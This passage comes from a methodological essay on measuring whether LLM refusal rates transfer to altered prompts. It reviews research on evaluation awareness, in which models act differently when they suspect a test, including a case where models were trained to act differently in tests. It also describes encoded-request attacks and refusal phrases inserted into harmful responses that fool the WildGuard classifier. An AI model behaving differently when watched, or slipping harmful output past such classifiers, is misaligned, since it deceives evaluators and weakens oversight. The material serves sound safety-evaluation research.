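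The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, and refusals were more common when the model mentioned a test. If the mentions caused all of those extra refusals, the rate without them would be 34.7%, and the test would have overstated the model's refusals by 10 points. That is close to a worst case, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose prompts that produced unusually many mentions.

The possible effect is much smaller on more typical prompts. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises a study of about 19 benchmarks by Aranguri and Bloom (2026). Between 3% and 6% of responses mentioned a test, and those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others. Even if 6% of responses mention a test and refuse 18 points more often as a result, the overall refusal rate rises by only about 1 point.

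A correlation like this can also arise without any effect of awareness, because a blatantly harmful prompt is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this problem. When Zhuang and Aranguri did so, Qwen3-32B still complied 32.1 points less often after mentioning a safety test than after mentioning a test of ability. But the order of events remains unclear, since a trace already leading to refusal may include a safety test as one more reason to refuse.

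Some mentions of a test may just be a habit that models pick up from training data. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* used 444 harmful prompts to follow an open reasoning model through its training. After the first stage, training on ordinary text, about 1.2% of the model's traces mentioned a test. The rate rose sharply when the model learned from example responses by DeepSeek-R1, about 21% of which mentioned a test. It fell in the next stage and rose again during reinforcement learning, for reasons the post does not establish.

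Direct requests from lists such as AdvBench produced far more mentions of being tested than FORTRESS's longer, more realistic prompts did. If awareness inflates refusal scores, it probably inflates them most on the standard lists. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each of six models' responses to honesty prompts from a test called MASK.

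### Changing what the model writes about tests

To find out whether mentioning a test affects refusal, Zhuang and Aranguri edited the traces. For each of 52 prompts, they took one response that didn't mention a test, replaced a sentence of its trace with a remark that the user might be testing the model, and had the model continue from there 50 times. They tried 12 versions of the remark, and the table shows six.

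| What the inserted remark says the user is testing | Refused, % |
|---|---|
| Ability to follow complex instructions | 48.8 |
| Capabilities | 55.9 |
| No purpose given | 58.7 |
| Safety | 61.7 |
| Willingness to produce harmful content | 68.5 |
| Ability to refuse | 70.7 |

The paper's main text reverses the direction of these effects in places, stating that remarks about safety increased compliance. Its tables and worked example both show that such remarks increased refusal.

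The top and bottom rows differ by 21.9 points, which the paper treats as its main result. But a remark about the ability to refuse also mentions refusal, so it may act as a hint. The remarks about "capabilities" and "safety" are a fairer comparison because they differ by only one word. Their gap is 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.5. The kind of test a model mentions therefore seems to affect refusal, but much less than the 32-point gap between unedited responses suggests.

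It is less certain that mentioning a test raises refusal at all. The refusal rate was higher with each of the 12 remarks than in the original responses (42.3%), but the original rate comes from one response per prompt, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The published comparison also has no neutral remark, so part of the rise could come from interrupting the trace.

Removing mentions of a test was harder than adding them. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut a trace just before such a mention and let the model continue, the model made the same kind of remark again in 66% of cases, usually within a few sentences. They report that Aranguri and Bloom had more success with Kimi K2.5, where the sentence about the test did appear to drive the change in refusal.

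Another approach is to change the model itself. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a classifier to detect test awareness in the internal activity of three reasoning models, then adjusted the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken that awareness. They published the work as *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* and also as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, after the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is watching.

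The adjustments changed awareness in the traces as intended. QwQ-32B showed awareness in 22.9% of its HarmBench traces before any adjustment, in none after one adjustment and in 54.7% after the other. But the judge model's ratings showed no significant change in how often the models carried out the harmful requests in HarmBench, the only standard refusal list in the study. The study could have missed a modest effect, because it used 100 requests and the judge may miss partial compliance.

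Abdelnabi and Salem did find changes on 150 harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution and the other an invented one.

| Tasks carried out, % | Real: unchanged | Real: less aware | Real: more aware | Invented: unchanged | Invented: less aware | Invented: more aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
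| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Greater awareness made two of the models much more willing to carry out harmful tasks and barely changed the third. Zhuang and Aranguri found the opposite when they inserted remarks about tests. Reducing awareness made Qwen3-32B twice as willing to carry out the real tasks and the other two models slightly less willing. Since Qwen3-32B complied more after either adjustment, some of its change may have come from the adjustments weakening refusal in general.

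"Awareness" may also cover two different beliefs. Believing that the user is checking whether it will refuse gives a model a reason to refuse, while believing that the whole situation is imaginary gives it a reason to comply, because nobody can get hurt. All three unchanged models complied far more often when the institution was invented, which fits the second belief. Complying may be reasonable in that case, since a forger has little use for a transcript from a university that doesn't exist. A test full of obviously fake names could therefore make a model look less safe than it is in real use.

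### Awareness that models don't mention

All of these studies except Nayan and colleagues' detect awareness mainly from what models write, so they can miss cases where a model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mentions a test in about 21% of cases in one evaluation, but picks out the test 79% of the time when shown a test record next to a real one (guessing would give 50%). The post argues that even slight suspicion could change behaviour. That is plausible, but being able to spot a test when asked doesn't show that a model was paying attention to the signs while it worked.

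Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. They trained coding models to use a certain programming style more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled one model's reasoning traces until none mentioned a test, and a 7-point difference in style remained. In a smaller replication with another model, the remaining difference was 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

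Evidence from commercial models mostly concerns other kinds of misbehaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from that model's system card. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

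Test awareness also differs widely between models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives figures from Neo Research, which placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for awareness, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. If awareness also affects refusal unevenly across models, it could change their ranking as well as their scores, but none of these scenarios tested whether a model refuses harmful requests.

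## How should a transfer test for a reasoning model be built and read?

A transfer test should change one known feature of the prompts and measure how refusal changes for both harmful and harmless requests. With a reasoning model, the tester also has to decide how long the model may reason and whether to include its reasoning trace in the scoring. Many standard benchmarks have too few prompts to show a difference of 5 percentage points in refusal rate between two models.

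### The procedure

1. State the claim in numbers before the test. A claim about level might be that refusal falls by less than 5 points on the new prompts. A claim about ranking names the models, and a claim about a training gain needs scores on both prompt sets from before and after training.
2. Take a list of harmful requests, remove near-duplicates, and write a second version of each that differs in one respect, such as language.
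3. Write a harmless partner on the same topic for each request, and change it in the same way.
4. Fix the scorer, system prompt, reasoning setting, token limit and temperature.
5. Sample each prompt several times, and test one model twice to see how far its score moves by chance.
6. Check some of the scorer's verdicts by hand for each model and prompt set.
7. Calculate the changes, with intervals that resample whole requests.

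A classifier two-sample test can confirm that two existing lists differ, but it can't show which difference matters.

A transfer test can easily change two things at once. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a test that replaces the letters of a request with look-alike characters and adds instructions that announce the encoding. To separate these changes, they ran an extra condition with the instructions and ordinary letters. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The table shows refusal discrimination (J) for four instruction-following models.

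| Model | Plain request | Instructions added | Instructions and altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The instructions alone caused most of Llama's loss, while the altered letters caused nearly all of Qwen's. A test without harmless requests would not have shown either loss, because all four models refused at least 88% of the fully encoded harmful requests. Llama refused 98% of them, but it also refused 99% of the harmless ones.

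Harmless prompts matter just as much for measuring a training gain. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through its published training stages and found that J rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain requests and from 0.20 to 0.46 on encoded ones. The gain transferred in full, although J stayed 0.34 lower on encoded requests. Refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94% over the same stages, so a test using only harmful requests would have shown no benefit.

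### How much refusal varies between samples

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often the outcome changes when the same request is repeated. Larsen sent each of 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

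Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. With five responses per request, the label changed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even at temperature 0, which should always give the same response. The judge also caused some of the changes, giving mixed labels for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen2.5 7B had given five identical responses.

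Much of this instability involves partial answers. Counting them as refusals cuts the average share of unstable requests from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other kind.

A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of its 20 responses for 92.5% of requests. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a refusal rate based on single responses is off by less than 7.5 points. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures.

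The best temperature for most purposes is the one users will get. Ri and colleagues used each developer's recommended setting, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. Using a single temperature for all models is simpler, but it may mean testing some of them at a setting nobody uses.

Testing the same model twice shows how much of a difference could be noise. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a condition, J changed by 0.01 to 0.06, so a single run can't establish a change of that size.

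### Traces that run out of room

A token limit that suits an instruction-following model, such as HarmBench's 512 tokens, can invalidate a test of a reasoning model by cutting off its responses before they reach an answer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model finished only 37.4% of its responses within that limit. It got 99.0% of the finished responses right, compared with 31.8% of the rest. In a refusal test, a reasoning trace without an answer is neither a refusal nor compliance, but a scorer may label it as either.

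Larsen's results for Qwen3 8B may contain this error. The model reasons by default, and the published settings list a 512-token limit and don't mention turning reasoning off. It refused 92.5% of the requests, the highest rate among the four models. Ri and colleagues allowed the same model 16,384 tokens of reasoning, and their rates imply that it would comply with about 32% of a similar mix of requests. The scorers differ too, so cut-off traces may explain only part of the gap.

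When a model reached their reasoning limit, Ri and colleagues closed the trace and made it answer. They had to do this for at most 0.88% of responses from models without added safety training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, instead asked the question again, up to three times, and counted exhausted limits separately. A separate count is safer because Yin and colleagues found that forcing an early answer can change whether a model refuses. The tester can then calculate the refusal rate twice, first counting every cut-off response as a refusal and then counting every one as compliance. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the limit is too low.

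Cut-offs can also be more common for one kind of prompt than another. In one condition of *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), 19% of responses to harmless prompts reached the limit, compared with fewer than 6% of responses to harmful prompts. If the scorer counted unfinished responses as refusals, J would fall even though the model's judgement hadn't changed.

### Harmful and hidden traces

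*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled traces and answers separately and found unsafe traces that ended in safe answers, even though the overall rates were nearly equal, with 46% of traces and 45% of answers unsafe. Because overall rates can hide such cases, a tester should report how often only the trace is unsafe, only the answer is unsafe, both are, or neither is.

Scoring traces also adds error. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that label text as harmful or harmless, and 14 of them did worst on traces. WildGuard, a common choice, had an F1 score of 69.9 for answers and 59.6 for traces. If the unsafe rate rises when traces are counted, scorer error could therefore explain part of the rise. Answers should be scored without the trace, which could influence the verdict.

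If a company hides its model's reasoning traces, outsiders can draw conclusions only about the model's answers, but they should still vary the reasoning setting where the service allows it. In Kaplan, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. This experiment measured bad advice rather than refusal, but a tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed nearly all of the change.

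Some outcomes reflect the service or the scorer more than the model. In Li and colleagues' study of refusal styles, a safety filter blocked 2% of requests before the model could respond, and the judge model refused to classify 0.5% of responses. A tester should count these cases separately.

### Refusal or inability

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much useless answers can lower a StrongREJECT score. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model, which had no instruction training, to be an assistant. The table shows StrongREJECT results for the base model and three of the trained models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column divides the score by the share of requests that the model didn't refuse.

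| Model | Refused, % | StrongREJECT score | Average score when not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61 | 16.9 | 43 |
| Trained by Grok 4.7 | 63 | 34.4 | 93 |
| Trained by Muse Spark 1.3 | 64 | 31.4 | 87 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54 | 43.6 | 95 |

The base model refused slightly less often than the models trained by Grok and Muse Spark but scored only about half as high because, according to Huang and colleagues, its other answers were seldom useful. Its average score of 43 suggests that some were useful, but far fewer than for the trained models. If the base model became more capable without learning to refuse more, its score would probably rise.

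New prompts that a model can't read have the same effect, as Morse code did in SORRY-Bench. Mistral 7B couldn't read one of the encodings that Zhang and colleagues tried, and it refused every request in that encoding, harmful or harmless. A tester should therefore check that the model understands the harmless partners in the new form before drawing conclusions about safety.

### When the scorer's errors depend on the prompts

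A scorer that makes the same errors on both prompt sets usually gets the direction of a change right. If the true unsafe rate is u, and the scorer catches a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

measured rate = s × u + f × (1 − u)

If s and f are the same for both sets, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (s − f). But s may differ between the sets. Suppose 20% of responses are unsafe on both, and the scorer catches 90% of them on plain prompts and 60% on disguised ones, with no false alarms. The measured rates are then 18% and 12%, so the model appears safer on disguised prompts even though the true rate is the same.

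A fault in guard models could cause this. In August 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe*, by Feng, Zang and colleagues, reported the effect of inserting a stock refusal phrase into harmful responses without removing the harmful content. At the start of a response, at least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% for phrases that didn't express refusal. WildGuard caught about 67% of the original responses, but only about 30% with the most effective phrase added.

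WildGuard's training data probably explains much of this. It contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so WildGuard could learn to treat refusal wording as proof of safety. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses failed in about 5% of cases, roughly as often as they did with unrelated phrases. The guards differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that the training data is the cause.

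The fault matters most for models that apologise and then comply. If disguised prompts produce more of these responses than plain ones, a guard will miss more harmful responses on the disguised set. Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves, so their rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary tests. At least one of the three phrases also switched WildGuard's separate refusal label from compliance to refusal for 51.5% of the harmful responses.

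To detect such faults, people should label a random sample of responses from each model and prompt set without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to include responses the scorer passed as well as ones it flagged, because checking only the flagged responses would reveal false alarms but not harmful responses the scorer missed.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends Models A and B 200 harmful requests, each in a plain and a reworded version, and samples ten responses to each version from each model. The table sorts the requests by how many of the ten responses were refusals.

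| Number of requests | A, plain | A, reworded | B, plain | B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Overall refusal rate | 98% | 76% | 99% | 81% |

Refusal falls by 22 points for A and 18 points for B, so it seems to carry over better for B, by 4 points. To get an interval for that difference, the tester draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all 40 responses to each request. The tester recalculates the difference, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

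A formula gives nearly the same answer here. For each request, subtract B's drop in refusal from A's. The result is 0 for 120 requests, 0.4 for 40, 0.6 for 20 and −1.0 for 20. These values have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.408, so

standard error = 0.408 / √200 = 0.029

and the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points. The test can't show which model held up better. The drops themselves are clear, with intervals of about 17 to 27 points for A and 14 to 22 for B.

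Treating all the responses as independent would give an interval of 1.3 to 6.7 points and wrongly suggest that B had done better, because ten responses to one request are not ten separate pieces of evidence about other requests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns against this mistake. Sampling more responses per request also stops helping much fairly soon. The margin of error would be about 8 points with one response per request, 5.7 with ten, and about 5.4 with an unlimited number.

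Suppose that A refuses 5% of the plain harmless partners and 7% of the reworded ones, while B refuses 6% and 30%. Both models have a J of 0.93 on the plain requests, but on the reworded ones A's falls to 0.69 and B's to 0.51. B refuses more of the reworded harmful requests than A does largely because it refuses more reworded requests of every kind.

### How many prompts does a 5-point gap need?

A test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is 2.8 times its standard error, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of requests needed is therefore

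n = (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a 5-point difference in the example requires (2.8 × 0.408 / 0.05)², or about 520 requests. JailbreakBench's 100 requests would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Kaplan's set of 35 HarmBench requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

Simply comparing two refusal rates can take even more prompts if each rate comes from different prompts. The table assumes one response per prompt.

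| True refusal rates | Prompts needed for each rate |
|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |

Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a standard guide to such paired comparisons.

A test needs more prompts when some of them are related. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and r is the correlation of results within a group. With six paraphrases of each request and a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 3.5 times as many prompts.

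Comparing many models also produces false differences. Ten models form 45 pairs, so at the 5% level about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten were equally safe. *evalci* adjusts for this.

### Near-perfect scores

Models that score close to 100% can still differ greatly. Suppose one model refuses 98% of plain requests and another 99.9%. In the earlier bell-curve picture, a rewording that makes every request seem two standard deviations less harmful would lower their refusal rates to 52% and 86%. The first rate falls by 46 points and the second by 14, though the rewording changed both models' estimates of harm by the same amount. A larger drop therefore doesn't always mean a model is more sensitive to wording. This is one reason to include prompts that the models refuse only some of the time, as Ri and colleagues did when they left the near-saturated standard lists out of their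 main test.

The usual margin-of-error calculations also fail for perfect scores. If a model refuses all 100 requests, both the standard formula and resampling give a margin of error of zero, but a model that answers 3% of such requests would still refuse all 100 about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the standard formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred prompts. Exact binomial intervals avoid the zero margin when each prompt gets one response.

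### What each result permits a tester to conclude

To show that refusal stayed the same, the tester has to choose an acceptable margin beforehand, and the whole 90% interval for the difference has to fall inside it. A small measured difference isn't enough. The conclusions below apply only to the kind of change tested, and they assume that checking verdicts by hand found no scoring fault large enough to explain the result.

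| Result | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The interval for the change in refusal of harmful requests lies inside the margin, and so does the one for harmless requests | The level transfers |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin | Nothing yet; the test needs more prompts |
| Refusal falls for harmful requests and stays the same for harmless ones, and the harmful answers are useful | The level doesn't transfer, because the model misses harm in the new form |
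| Refusal of harmful requests holds, but refusal of harmless ones rises sharply | The model reacts partly to the form of the request, so its high refusal rate isn't evidence of good judgement |
| One model is clearly safer than another on both prompt sets, though both refuse less on the new one | The ranking of these two models transfers, but the level doesn't |
| Each model is clearly safer on one of the two sets | The ranking doesn't transfer |
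| The models tie near 100% on the standard set and differ on the new one | The standard set was too easy to rank them, so there was no ranking to transfer |
| Training raises J by a similar amount on both sets | The training gain transfers, even if J is lower on the new set |
| Refusal falls, but the answers are useless | The model may lack ability, and a more capable version could be less safe |
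| The result changes when cut-off responses count as compliance instead of refusal | The token limit is too low for a conclusion |
| Answers are safe but traces often aren't | The answers pass, but a service that shows traces may still expose users to harmful content |
| The model passes with reasoning on and fails with it off | The score applies only with reasoning on |
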